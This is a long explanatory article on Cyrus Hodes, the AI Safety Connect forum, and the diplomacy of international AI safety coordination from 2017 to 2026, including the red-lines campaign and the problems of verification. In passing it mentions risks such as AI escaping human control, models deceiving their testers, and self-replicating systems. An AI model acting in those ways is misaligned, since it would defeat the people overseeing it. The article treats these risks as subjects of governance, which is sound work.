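# Cyrus Hodes on international coordination and the global governance of AI safety

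## Who Cyrus Hodes is and what he argued before 2024

Cyrus Hodes is a co-founder of AI Safety Connect (AISC), which brings governments, companies and researchers together to discuss the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). He started it with Nicolas Miailhe, with whom he has worked on AI policy since 2015. AISC meets alongside the international AI summits and the United Nations General Assembly. Hodes studied at Sciences Po and Paris II University and has a master's degree in public administration from Harvard, according to his OECD biography. His views matter because, as an organiser, he has a say in which ministers and company executives meet and what they discuss. He is not a technical researcher or a government official.

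Hodes also co-founded Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, and was a partner at FoundersX Ventures, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm. This experience gives him some standing with companies as well as officials, but it also means he is not a detached observer of the industry.

### Basic terms and the AI summits

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, usually without power to regulate. The institutes have begun to look for gaps in each other's work. An adviser to the Canadian institute said at an AISC meeting in September 2025 that it was focusing on synthetic content because similar organisations had paid it too little attention, according to *AI Safety Connect Addresses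 a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly* in Communications of the ACM.

Hodes's author page at Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, describes AISC as a "Track 1.5 diplomacy organisation". In diplomacy, Track 1 talks are between officials, and Track 2 talks are between private persons. Track 1.5 talks include both officials and non-officials, such as company staff and researchers. Officials can test an idea there without committing their governments to it, but nothing the participants agree on is binding.

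A middle power is a state with economic or diplomatic weight that is not one of the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. All four hosts of the AI summits fit this description:

- Bletchley Park, United Kingdom, November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that recognised the potential for catastrophic harm from frontier AI.
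- Seoul, South Korea, May 2024. Sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to publish how they would manage severe risks from their models.
- Paris, France, February 2025. The hosts widened the agenda from safety to investment, jobs and public benefit. AISC met for the first time alongside this summit.
- New Delhi, India, February 2026. This was the first summit of the series in the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania), and its emphasis moved further, towards the uses of AI for development.

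### The early case for global coordination

Hodes was arguing for international governance of AI about six years before the Bletchley summit, mainly at The Future Society, a think tank that began in 2014 at the Harvard Kennedy School of Government. In 2015 he and Miailhe created the AI Initiative within it, a group of students, researchers, alumni and business executives interested in how AI affects business and society. Sources differ on his role in The Future Society. Communications of the ACM calls both men co-founders, but a joint text by Economou, Miailhe and Hodes on a meeting of US and Chinese business leaders calls only Miailhe a co-founder and lists Hodes as a senior adviser.

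The AI Initiative's largest early project was an online "civic debate" on how to govern AI. Foresight for Development's *Governing the rise of Artificial Intelligence* gives its dates as 7 September 2017 to 31 March 2018. Anyone could join, in English, French, Chinese, Japanese or Russian. Participants wrote proposals and voted on them, and moderators condensed the results for policymakers.

Hodes gave his reasons in The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* (2018). "The AI revolution is a global phenomenon that calls for global coordination," he said, and he argued that coordination required a conversation across borders. The debate was meant to "confront and align value systems" between the United States, Europe, China, Japan, Russia and others. He planned to take the results to governments in Europe, Asia, the Gulf and North America, and to the European Union and the OECD.

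Hodes moved quickly from conversation to agreement in the interview. He did not address the problem that governments might understand each other's values very well and still refuse a rule that takes away an advantage. He also measured success by activity, counting the number and diversity of participants and the time visitors spent on the platform, which would not have shown whether a government had changed its policy.

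The Future Society's *A Global Civic Debate on Governing the Rise of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reports the final figures. About 2,200 people took part and cast 2,074 votes. Only 702 of them wrote anything, producing 1,291 proposals. The 17 partner organisations came from Europe, North America, Japan and China, with none from Africa, Latin America or South Asia, so the debate was not yet fully global.

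The Future Society published the report under its own name, so the proposals belong to the organisation and the participants, not to Hodes personally, but they do show what kind of institution his circle had in mind. The most developed proposal was an Intergovernmental Panel on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which a large group of scientists from many disciplines would carry out regular assessments. The reasoning was that governments need common facts before they can agree on the problems, let alone on policy. The report also recommended moving from "United States versus China" to "United States with China" by narrowing the two countries' differences in technical standards, business models and general outlook.

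The Future Society was more cautious about binding rules. It favoured what it called soft governance, meaning technical standards, ethical guidelines and codes of conduct, and asked governments only to "explore the need" for treaties on data flows, autonomous drones and lethal autonomous weapons. Diplomatic Courier, a global affairs magazine, reported one stronger suggestion from the debate, a global ethics committee that would act as a watchdog over companies.

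The report also argues that without governance, companies or nations may enter a "race to the ethical bottom", because those who move first take market share from those who take precautions. This is a better reason for international coordination than the fact that AI crosses borders, because it explains why one careful country or company cannot solve the problem alone. The argument has lasted better than some of the report's other ideas, such as its optimism about blockchain.

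After The Future Society convened a US–China meeting in Half Moon Bay, California, Economou and his two co-authors argued that if there is a race, the leading competitors have to be part of any solution. They wrote that an international framework for AI could not succeed without the support of the two largest investors in the technology, and called the meeting a proof of concept for building "bridges of understanding". The premise is plausible, but it has the uncomfortable consequence of giving Washington and Beijing a veto each. The three men responded by appealing to pragmatism and cooperation, and did not say what other countries should do if either government refused.

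Hodes's other main venue was Dubai. He advised the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI and, according to the OECD biography, spent two years convening the Global Governance of AI Roundtable at the city's annual World Government Summit. Almost 100 participants from more than 20 countries attended the first session on 10 February 2018. In the organisers' press release, *UAE Hosts World's First International Forum on Global Governance of AI* (Business Wire, 2018), Hodes praised the minister's leadership and said the event could serve as a model for the "much needed international governance of technologies".

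The second session, in 2019, drew 250 experts. The organisers had also become more ambitious, and the World Government Summit's *Governance of A.I. Roundtable* announced a governance framework with "international legitimacy". It is unclear where that legitimacy would have come from, because one government was hosting the roundtable at its own summit and the experts had no mandate to speak for other states. They could make recommendations, and the more realistic hope was that some officials would take these back to their governments.

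### Projects on data, climate and computing power

Besides making these general arguments, Hodes worked on several projects with more practical aims. Most were based on the assumption that AI could do a great deal of good but was held back by a lack of data, expertise or measurement.

Hodes led work at The Future Society on the Global Data Access Framework, whose partners wanted public bodies and companies to share data so that AI could help achieve the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 17 goals on matters such as poverty, health and climate. Romanoff (2020), who worked at UN Global Pulse, the Secretary-General's initiative on big data, wrote in *Opportunities of Data Sharing and the Global Data Access Framework (Data Commons)* that many data-sharing schemes existed but had not reached the necessary scale. She wrote that investors lacked evidence that sharing paid off, holders and users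 of data had no proper marketplace, and there was no common approach to privacy.

The partners, who included UN Global Pulse and the consultancy McKinsey, chose to begin with small test cases. In Dubai, a retailer's sales records and the health sector's patient data would help to predict diabetes in a given area. In Uganda, data on people's movements would help the health ministry prevent outbreaks of infectious disease instead of only responding to them. More than 100 institutions took part in three workshops, but by January 2020 the partners were still looking for funding and working out the technical design, and Romanoff marked the test-case plans as preliminary. The project is good evidence that Hodes and his colleagues could gather institutions around an idea, but much weaker evidence that doing so leads to a working system.

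Hodes sat on the steering committee of AI Commons and led its work on responsible AI. Its founders believed that many problems suited to AI never reached the people who could solve them, so they proposed a shared platform in *Towards AI and Data Commons*, from the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications. People would describe their problems there, AI practitioners would help judge whether solutions were feasible, and successful pilots would grow into global services.

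Hodes worked on climate at the Global Partnership on AI, a forum in which governments and experts discuss the technology. In their report for the partnership, Clutton-Brock, Rolnick and colleagues list him as an "Invited Specialist" in the climate project's steering group, which Miailhe co-led. In the OECD's *A responsible AI strategy for climate action* (2021), the committee behind the project advised governments to improve access to climate data, fund research according to its likely effect on the climate, and support uses such as forecasting solar power. It also advised them to count the emissions that AI itself causes and to avoid paying for applications that work against climate goals. The committee warned against "techno-solutionism", the belief that technology alone will solve a social problem. It assumed that governments needed guidance to gain AI's climate benefits without adding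 to the damage.

He also belonged to the OECD's expert group on AI compute and climate. Compute is the processing power needed to train and run AI models. The OECD's *AI Compute and the Environment* explains that the group was helping to build a basic framework for measuring each country's compute, on the assumption that policymakers need such figures to plan computing infrastructure or limit its environmental impact. Of all these projects, this one dealt most directly with the physical resources behind frontier AI, but its purpose was planning and environmental policy, not the control of dangerous models.

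Most of Hodes's experience before 2024 was with projects like these, which posed an easier political problem than AI safety does. A hospital and a retailer that share data can both gain, and the main task is to organise the sharing. Rival companies or states that agree to hold back a profitable technology each have a reason to break the agreement, so they need a way to check on one another.

### Artificial general intelligence and catastrophic risk in the early texts

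Catastrophic risk, the risk of harm on a very large scale, was a minor topic in Hodes's early writing and events. When he later concentrated on it, he was giving higher priority to a subject he had already addressed.

The clearest evidence is *The Third Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Miailhe and Hodes, 2017), an article Hodes wrote with his long-standing partner. They distinguished the narrow AI of the time, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo, from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to perform any intellectual task that a human can. They noted that experts' forecasts for AGI ranged from ten years to never. In a footnote they cited a review of surveys in which the median dates for a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI fell between 2035 and 2050. They thought AGI would amplify the social and economic consequences of AI by at least an order of magnitude.

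They then considered a superintelligence that improves itself at an exponential rate. They called this scenario speculative but accepted that it would have "potentially existential consequences for mankind and intelligent life", and recommended a reasonable debate among experts and the public to support "responsible investment choices and risk management". In the next paragraph they excluded both AGI and superintelligence from the rest of the article.

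For practical reasons, Miailhe and Hodes wanted a definition of AI narrow enough for analysis. That was defensible in 2017, when even the most advanced systems worked only within the tasks their designers had set. But the definition limited what the article could cover. The remaining pages deal with data, national strategies and the prospect that a dozen American and Chinese companies would come to control AI. Miailhe and Hodes describe governments as funders of research and competitors for technological dominance, and they propose no international institution.

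The civic debate followed a similar pattern. The report said that anxieties over the loss of human safety and control "merit careful consideration", but treated them largely as an obstacle to public acceptance of AI. General intelligence and superintelligence came up in connection with human identity and humanity's place in the world. The four groups of recommendations covered decision-making, global governance, data and unemployment. None of them mentioned AGI, even though the partners included the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, both of which work on catastrophic risks.

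*Takeaways from the World Government Summit 2019* (Havrda, 2019) lists the governance of AGI development among the topics of the February 2019 roundtable in Dubai, along with explainable AI, geopolitics and AI in developing countries. Havrda, who worked on policy at the AI company GoodAI, came away favouring agreements on how to distribute AGI's benefits and a joint international effort to build it, a "CERN for AI" named after the European physics laboratory. These were Havrda's conclusions, not Hodes's, but they show that participants in a forum Hodes convened were discussing international arrangements for AGI more than four years before Bletchley.

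In a World Economic Forum podcast episode on regulating generative AI, which produces text and images, Hodes said he had "no doubt" that machines more intelligent than humans could solve almost any of humanity's great challenges. He also thought it "extremely important now to think about regulation", because generative AI had greatly increased AI's impact on society.

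## AI safety as a matter for diplomacy: Paris and the United Nations, 2024 to 2025

With AISC, Hodes began working on how to get rival companies and states to accept limits on a profitable technology, a problem his earlier projects had mostly avoided. Populer, an online directory, dates the founding to 2024 and lists Hodes as founder and Miailhe as co-founder. The directory's dates are unreliable, since it places the Paris summit a year too early, and AISC itself counts from its first meeting in February 2025.

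### How AISC works and the reasoning behind it

AISC holds invitation-only meetings about every six months. Miailhe explained in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) that safety discussions need "a faster tempo" than a yearly summit. The meetings combine public panels and demonstrations of safety tools with closed sessions, some of which are trust-building exercises. Companies can admit weaknesses in the closed sessions without publicity, but outsiders cannot tell what these sessions achieve.

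Miailhe also said that companies are spending billions and perhaps trillions of dollars on frontier AI, and that safety is not keeping pace. He said AISC wants to steer the debate towards "commonsensical AI risk management", bring in the "global majority" (its usual term for the Global South) and show governments practical tools for coordination. Hodes told participants in New York that AISC aims for "shared understanding" and "responsibility mechanisms" across sectors, according to Communications of the ACM. The term "responsibility mechanisms" does not specify who would answer to whom, or for what.

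The argument for putting labs and governments in the same room runs as follows:

1. Frontier labs hold most of the knowledge, because they build the models and test them before anyone else can.
2. Governments hold the authority. Only they can oblige a company to add safeguards or delay a release, but they rely on the labs for much of the information they need to do so.
3. Neither can act alone. A government cannot control a model that a company builds in another country, and a lab that slows down by itself loses ground to its competitors.
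4. Trust takes time to build, so the work has to begin before a crisis.

In its press text for the New York meeting, which Electronics Media published as *AI Safety Connect advances the discussion around AI risks*, AISC argued for joint action on the grounds that no single lab or country can contain the harms of advanced AI. Miailhe described AISC's work as "infrastructure for collective action" that should exist before AI reaches "dangerous thresholds".

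The argument is most persuasive on timing. In an emergency, officials who already know a lab's safety staff will spend less time working out whom to call and whether to believe them. But familiarity does not remove the commercial pressure to move fast. In Technology and Security's podcast interview *Velocity Shock* (2026), Miailhe acknowledged that self-government by companies under heavy competition is not enough without regulation and enforcement.

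### Paris, February 2025

The speakers at AISC's first meeting came from universities, nonprofits and technology companies in many countries, according to *Communications of the ACM*. *Reflections on the 2025 AI Action Summit*, by OpenMined, a nonprofit whose director attended, mentions policymakers, safety researchers and frontier labs among the guests at AISC and a similar forum on AI security. Neither account mentions an agreement or a joint statement. Governments seem to have played a visible role, as speakers and co-hosts, only from the second meeting.

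The official summit strengthened the case for AISC. According to TIME's *AI regulation takes backseat Paris summit*, governments and companies had agreed after Seoul that they would define red lines in Paris, meaning internationally agreed limits on what AI may be used for or allowed to do, but the summit defined none. President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI infrastructure, and US Vice President JD Vance told delegates that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, called the summit "a real belly-flop". In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape*, the Stanford scholar Rob Reich saw a turn towards national self-interest.

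A side meeting can keep a subject under discussion when the host government loses interest in it, but it is no substitute for the host's work, and the task governments had set for Paris remained undone.

### New York, September 2025

The second meeting took place at UN headquarters on 25 September 2025, during the General Assembly's high-level week. The UN missions of Singapore, Canada and Brazil co-hosted it with the UN Development Programme. The organisers included The Future Society, the safety research group FAR.AI and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, and they planned for about 100 participants. AISC also held a late reception at the Yale Club for diplomats, researchers and policy leaders, and counted 187 guests (AI Safety Connect, 2025).

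Ministers and senior officials from Finland, South Korea, Singapore and India spoke early in the meeting, mostly in general terms about human rights, prosperity and democratic access. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, came closer to AISC's theme when she said public trust "has to be earned". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio then set out the main dangers: extreme concentration of power, misuse for cyberattacks, disinformation or weapons, and AI that escapes human control. The physicist Anthony Aguirre argued that "certain systems should not be built or deployed".

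On a panel about industry, Chris Meserole, director of the Frontier Model Forum, explained how the industry body works with its members, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to identify thresholds of unacceptable risk, especially in biology and cybersecurity. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft called AISC and similar forums "young mechanisms" that would need contributions from civil society and academia as well as industry and government.

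Two of the speakers came from Chinese institutions. Coco Zhou, a senior vice president of the cloud company UCloud, said that customers worried most about leaks of private data. Qian Xiao of Tsinghua University and Wan Sie Lee, a Singaporean official, wanted safety institutes to find outside partners to review their research. The Chinese speakers' presence matters because Hodes had long argued, with Miailhe and Economou, that the leading competitors must be part of any solution. But neither speaker represented the Chinese government, and leaks of customer data are very different from the catastrophic risks that Bengio described. Communications of the ACM names no American official among the speakers either. The meeting put Chinese and American researchers and companies in contact, which is much less than talks between their governments.

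### The comparison with nuclear security and climate change

Hodes said in the press text for New York, "AI safety is no longer a technical issue—it is a diplomatic one." He called for the kind of cooperation that has governed nuclear security or climate change, and said AISC existed to keep this conversation going at the highest level.

Taken literally, the first sentence is wrong. Bengio told the New York meeting that researchers "don't know how to design AI that won't harm people", and diplomats cannot solve that problem for them. A more reasonable reading is that technical work will not be enough, because someone must also make sure every developer uses it.

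Nuclear history supports Hodes in one important respect, because it shows that enemies can agree on limits when they fear the same disaster. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA* points to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1975, both agreed during the Cold War. It also cites the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. Diplomats draw the comparison too. Costa Rica's foreign minister likened governing AI to "taming the atom", according to *The artificial intelligence we want*, from the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC).

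The comparison is less helpful on who has to comply. States built nuclear weapons and could promise to limit their own arsenals, but private firms develop frontier AI. A government that signs an agreement must therefore impose it on companies that may be better funded and better informed than its regulators. Miailhe said in the podcast that the balance between the firms and those who should hold them to account was too uneven, and he called AI safety institutes weak and underfunded. The Chemical Weapons Convention also covers private chemical plants, so this difficulty need not rule out an agreement, but much of the work would begin after governments sign it.

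Verification is harder still, because nobody has a measure of what an AI model can do that is equivalent to weighing uranium or counting warheads. Miailhe, whose company PRISM Eval tests models, called the science of measuring them "still an unsolved question". A model may behave differently from one run to the next, so a tester who sees no dangerous behaviour cannot easily show that it is absent. Published test questions also leak into training data, after which they are no longer useful. Miailhe suggested a treaty-based institution that would use cryptography to check certain computing operations in real time. That might be more practical, because large training runs need large data centres. But such checks would measure how much computing a company does, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous the resulting model is.

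Climate diplomacy is a doubtful model for AI, although both problems are caused in large part by private companies and have effects that cross borders. Governments have held annual UN climate conferences since 1995, and global emissions are higher now than they were then. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a more encouraging precedent, but few companies made those chemicals and substitutes were within reach. The Paris AI summit had also just tried something like the climate model. France presented it as AI's equivalent of a UN climate conference, according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, and the result was wider participation and less attention to safety.

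Both comparisons also face a problem of speed. Miah Hammond-Errey, who interviewed Miailhe for the podcast, objected that diplomacy takes years while AI capabilities advance in weeks. Miailhe replied that diplomacy had once "moved in seconds", and mentioned COVID and nuclear power. Leaders can react quickly once an emergency has begun, but AISC wants arrangements in place beforehand, and governments have usually taken years to negotiate those.

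### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The most specific proposal at the New York meeting came from a separate campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced it at the UN on 22 September 2025. Three days later its organisers, the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, presented it at AISC. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed by the launch, according to the campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

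The signatories urge governments to reach a political agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The campaign offers examples of red lines without endorsing a particular list. One would forbid people to use AI to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Another would forbid companies to build systems, for any purpose, that can copy themselves without human authorisation. A treaty would set common rules, national regulators would license and audit advanced systems, and an international technical body would verify compliance. Common rules would also prevent regulatory arbitrage, in which companies choose to operate under the weakest national rules.

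AISC hosted the presentation and also signed the Call as an organisation. Miailhe signed as an individual. Hodes is not among the signatories the campaign names, but it names only some of the more than 300, so his absence is weak evidence that he did not sign. His published remarks for the New York meeting do not mention the Call. Hodes co-founded an organisation that supports red lines with a deadline of 2026, but these sources do not show that he personally supports the deadline.

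The New York discussion of the Call was also rather one-sided. The speakers were Aguirre, who had just argued for red lines, and the campaign's two lead organisers, Niki Iliadis and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie. Iliadis did raise the worry that red lines would "stop innovation", and Aguirre answered that unregulated development is not the same as progress. Aguirre also said the Call represented "a very strong consensus", though that consensus was among the signatories and plainly did not extend to governments.

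By early December 2026 governments had not reached the agreement that the Call demands. The campaign had also named an easier target for the end of the year, either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing ministers launching them. Governments came closest in September 2026, when leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission wanted mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, though this stopped short of negotiating one, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The same month the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, pressed for red lines and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November Secretary-General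 António Guterres asked states to develop such a framework within a year, a timetable that ends almost a year after the Call's deadline.

The campaign has had more success in bringing people together. In its first six months it held six workshops in five countries, including one in New Delhi, and it has been in contact with diplomats from more than 20 countries. The organisers report that the same risks came up every time, including loss of control, cyberattacks and help with building weapons of mass destruction. This suggests some agreement on what to worry about, at least among people who chose to attend, but it leaves open where to draw each line and who should check compliance. The United States and China did agree in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons, but that promise concerned their own armed forces and required nothing of companies.

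### The new UN bodies and the American refusal

The General Assembly launched its Global Dialogue on AI Governance on the same day as AISC's New York meeting, also at UN headquarters. All 193 member states can take part in the Dialogue. A related body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, consists of 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks. Governments agreed to create both bodies in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024 and did so through a resolution of 26 August 2025, which every member state endorsed, according to UN News (2025). Neither body can make binding rules. The Panel resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on AI that The Future Society recommended in 2018.

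Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, nevertheless told the Security Council on 24 September 2025 that "we totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI, as Klare reported in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (2025). He put national sovereignty ahead of management by international organisations. President Trump held to this position a year later, telling the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

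The objection has some force, because an international body could be slow and could restrain American companies while competitors elsewhere ignored it. But sovereignty does not protect the United States from a dangerous model built in another country, which is the problem Hodes and Miailhe started from.

Neither Hodes nor AISC appears to have answered Kratsios directly. AISC's format partly addresses the concern about centralised control, because its meetings bind nobody. The Red Lines campaign argues that middle powers can make treaties even when the largest military powers refuse, as they did with the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons of 2017. The nuclear treaty is an awkward example, because no nuclear-armed state has joined it. A red lines treaty without the United States would similarly not cover most leading frontier labs, except where they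 sell to customers in member countries.

Miailhe came closest to a reply in the podcast. He acknowledged that a crisis of multilateralism was making coordination harder just as the need for it grew, yet said that his belief in closing the gap had become "much stronger". His reason, that "failure is not an option", explains why coordination is needed but is not evidence that it is likely. He had better evidence in the signs that Washington and Beijing were looking for a way to cooperate on AI's systemic risks. A bilateral deal would avoid the international bodies that Kratsios rejects, but it would also exclude the middle powers that co-host AISC's meetings. Miailhe called the prospect of a world led by two AI powers "extremely suffocating" for the rest.

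## Putting safety back on the agenda: New Delhi, February 2026

Hodes said in New Delhi on 18 February 2026, during the India AI Impact Summit, that "the word safety keeps missing from the title". He feared it was also missing from the agenda of these conferences and said AISC's goal was "to put it back", according to Asianet Newsable.

### The summit's name, programme and declaration

Hodes was right that the summits had dropped "safety" from their names. The Bletchley meeting was called the AI Safety Summit, but the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report* lists its successors as the AI Seoul Summit, the AI Action Summit and the AI Impact Summit. The United States also dropped "safety" when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

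A summit's name is weak evidence of its focus on safety, though. Companies made their strongest safety promises in Seoul, at a summit without "safety" in its title. They agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a limit set in advance. According to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, several of them had still not published the safety frameworks they promised.

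Safety was also on the programme in New Delhi. One of the summit's seven working groups dealt with "Safe and Trusted AI". Yoshua Bengio presented the International AI Safety Report, a review by international experts of the evidence on general-purpose AI, and discussed it on a panel with Singapore's minister Josephine Teo. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* summarises the panel. AISC's third event was part of the main proceedings. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes the summit as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference", with the spread of AI as its main theme, but notes that safety still came up in discussions of testing and standards.

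Balaraman Ravindran, the Indian computer scientist who chaired the safety working group, rejects the idea that the summit sidelined safety. In the podcast episode *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), he said that more than 60 per cent of the events dealt with "access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters". This category is so broad that the figure shows little about how much attention frontier risks received.

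Ravindran's argument about priorities is better. Countries that could use AI to improve basic health care and schooling have good reason to discuss those benefits first, and he thought opening with existential risk would have been counterproductive. He also counted job losses as a safety issue, so people who disagree about the summit are partly disagreeing about what "safety" means. The Global Network Initiative's *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* describes the same problem at another meeting, where participants from the Global South did not share the usual focus on frontier and existential risks.

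But by June, four months after the summit, Ravindran was also discussing a frontier risk that affected India, from models that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on their own. He said that people had not expected this, and that India had to rely on foreign models to defend itself.

The official documents support Hodes much more strongly. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), which the Indian embassy in Belgrade published in full, never uses the word "safety". Under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", governments recognised the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and technical solutions. They also recognised a voluntary Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tests, tools and good practice. Ravindran said the organisers had not secured enough money to do development work for it. The agenda of one working group meeting, in CeRAI's *IndiaAI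 Impact Summit 2026*, includes a keynote on an "AI Safety Commons". If that was the same project, its name in the declaration no longer included "safety". IAPS points out that the declaration also omits frontier AI, unlike those from Bletchley and Seoul.

The declaration's mild wording made it easy to sign. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that 88 countries and international organisations adopted it, including the United States and China. The Indian government later counted 91, according to New India Samachar (2026). The United States had refused to sign the Paris statement a year earlier. It still opposed binding rules in New Delhi, where Kratsios repeated that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

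AI companies separately agreed to the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, promising to share anonymised information on how people use AI and to improve testing in different languages and settings. Within hours, Hodes called the commitments important but said they did not address "how safety decisions are actually made at the frontier", how companies assess risks before deployment, or how they answer for failures. "We need more," he said, according to Lokmat Times' *AISC, DGA Group convene industry leaders to address frontier AI safety* (2026). This is a better complaint than the one about titles because it identifies three gaps that a later agreement could fill. Ravindran acknowledged that the negotiators had kept the commitments "lightweight" and that two companies had still declined to sign.

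In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) agree with Hodes that the summits have made "a clear move away from governance and safety". They also criticise the exclusion of civil society from the main discussions. They name AISC among the side events that have become more formal venues for people left out of the main agenda, which is a mixed success for an organisation that wants safety back on that agenda.

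### AISC's three events

AI Safety Connect held its main event at the Imperial Hotel on 18 February, with the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI as co-host. About 250 officials, researchers and company staff attended. According to the event page, the aim was to discuss "practical coordination mechanisms". The organisers feared that safety standards were splitting along geopolitical lines and that safety might become "a privilege of advanced economies".

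The day included nine panels, a fair for safety tools, and sessions on modelling risks and on whether governments should buy or build their own language models. Lucilla Sioli, director of the European AI Office, said 27 companies had signed up to the EU's voluntary codes of practice. Andrew Forrest, founder of the Minderoo Foundation, called it "absolutely irresponsible" to release AI's power without regulating its dangers.

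Minderoo was also one of AISC's funders, along with the Future of Life Institute, Sympatico Ventures and AISTOF. Eileen Donahoe, a former American diplomat who founded Sympatico Ventures, moderated the policymakers' panel two days later, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, spoke on it. People who already shared AISC's concerns had prominent places on its programme, though there is nothing improper in this.

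On the evening of 19 February, AISC and the advisory firm DGA Group brought industry leaders together to discuss how the private sector could help shape safety practices and standards. AISC's *Shared Responsibility* argues that because frontier labs and large cloud companies control most of the resources, the way they manage risk increasingly determines what everyone else can trust. On the first panel, staff of Google DeepMind, Mastercard and ServiceNow discussed how companies make safety decisions. The second panel, on conflicting national standards, included Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center is an American government body, and AISC does not seem to have managed to include one in New York.

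Hodes said afterwards that "the will to take safety seriously is genuinely present in this room". He and Miailhe asked the companies to work towards a shared language on safety, to write standards jointly with governments, and to return with a commitment, a pilot project or a metric. The third request was the most useful because it gave AISC a way to judge its next meeting.

The policymakers' panel on 20 February was meant to identify gaps in international coordination and steps that governments could take within months. The speakers were Teo, Malaysia's digital minister Gobind Singh Deo, OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann, Sangbu Kim of the World Bank, and Tallinn. Hodes was not on the panel. Cormann said governments and companies should occasionally pause to test and audit AI systems. Tallinn called for a general slowdown because he was more worried about the race inside the leading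 labs than about how people use AI. Kim said safety was underfunded and urged everyone to set money aside for it when they first design a system.

Few publicly verifiable results followed. Miailhe told the audience that AISC would soon publish the results of its closed-door talks with industry leaders, but it does not appear to have done so. A minister from the Indian state of Telangana said the state would be a "regulatory co-builder" with AISC and similar initiatives, but did not specify what it would build.

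Teo's promise was more concrete. She said that Singapore would update its Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for AI safety research, and that it needed better testing tools within a year. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) appeared in July and names people from Huawei, Ant Group, Tsinghua University, Microsoft and Japan's AI safety institute, so Singapore had involved both Chinese and American companies. AISC can claim little credit for this, because the update was already planned when Teo announced it.

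### The case for including middle powers and the Global South

The first argument for including these countries is that they bear the harms of systems built elsewhere. At an AISC press briefing that week, Renata Dwan of the Simon Institute, which works on long-term governance, said that 40 per cent of ChatGPT's users live in middle-income countries and that 40 per cent use it for health advice. She asked whether developers had trained such systems on diseases common in India, Nigeria or Indonesia, according to DQ Channels' *AI Safety Connect debates on risks, digital divide and industry implications*.

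Tests by the leading safety institutes may miss such failures, because they mostly examine whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks, deceive its testers or act on its own. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* explains that a model can pass all these tests and still be unsafe in another country, because the people and institutions around it are different. A new network of research groups from the Global South plans to address this gap with multilingual tests and guidelines for public procurement, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South*.

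The second argument is that these countries have some power. CIOL (2026) reports that speakers at the AISC briefing mentioned coalitions, procurement and standards. A health ministry that buys an AI system can require the seller to test it in local languages. One small buyer has little influence, but a company may find it cheaper to meet a common requirement from 20 countries than to lose them all as customers. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute made this case for "demand-side countries" acting together. Donahoe added market access and new forms of regulation, and thought "leading from the middle" might prove more powerful than people had expected. Dutch Prime Minister Dick Schoof told AISC's main event that middle powers were "not powerless spectators" and made up the largest part of the world economy.

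Singapore and Malaysia show what this might involve. Teo admitted that small states "don't always get to set the rules" for technology from abroad. She compared AI with aviation, which she had worked on earlier in her career. An airport must leave extra time or distance after an Airbus A380 takes off, because the aircraft disturbs the air behind it. Officials need research, tests and simulations in different weather to determine the safe distance, and airlines would struggle to comply if every country chose a different figure. She concluded that governments should invest in testing and work towards standards that are compatible across borders.

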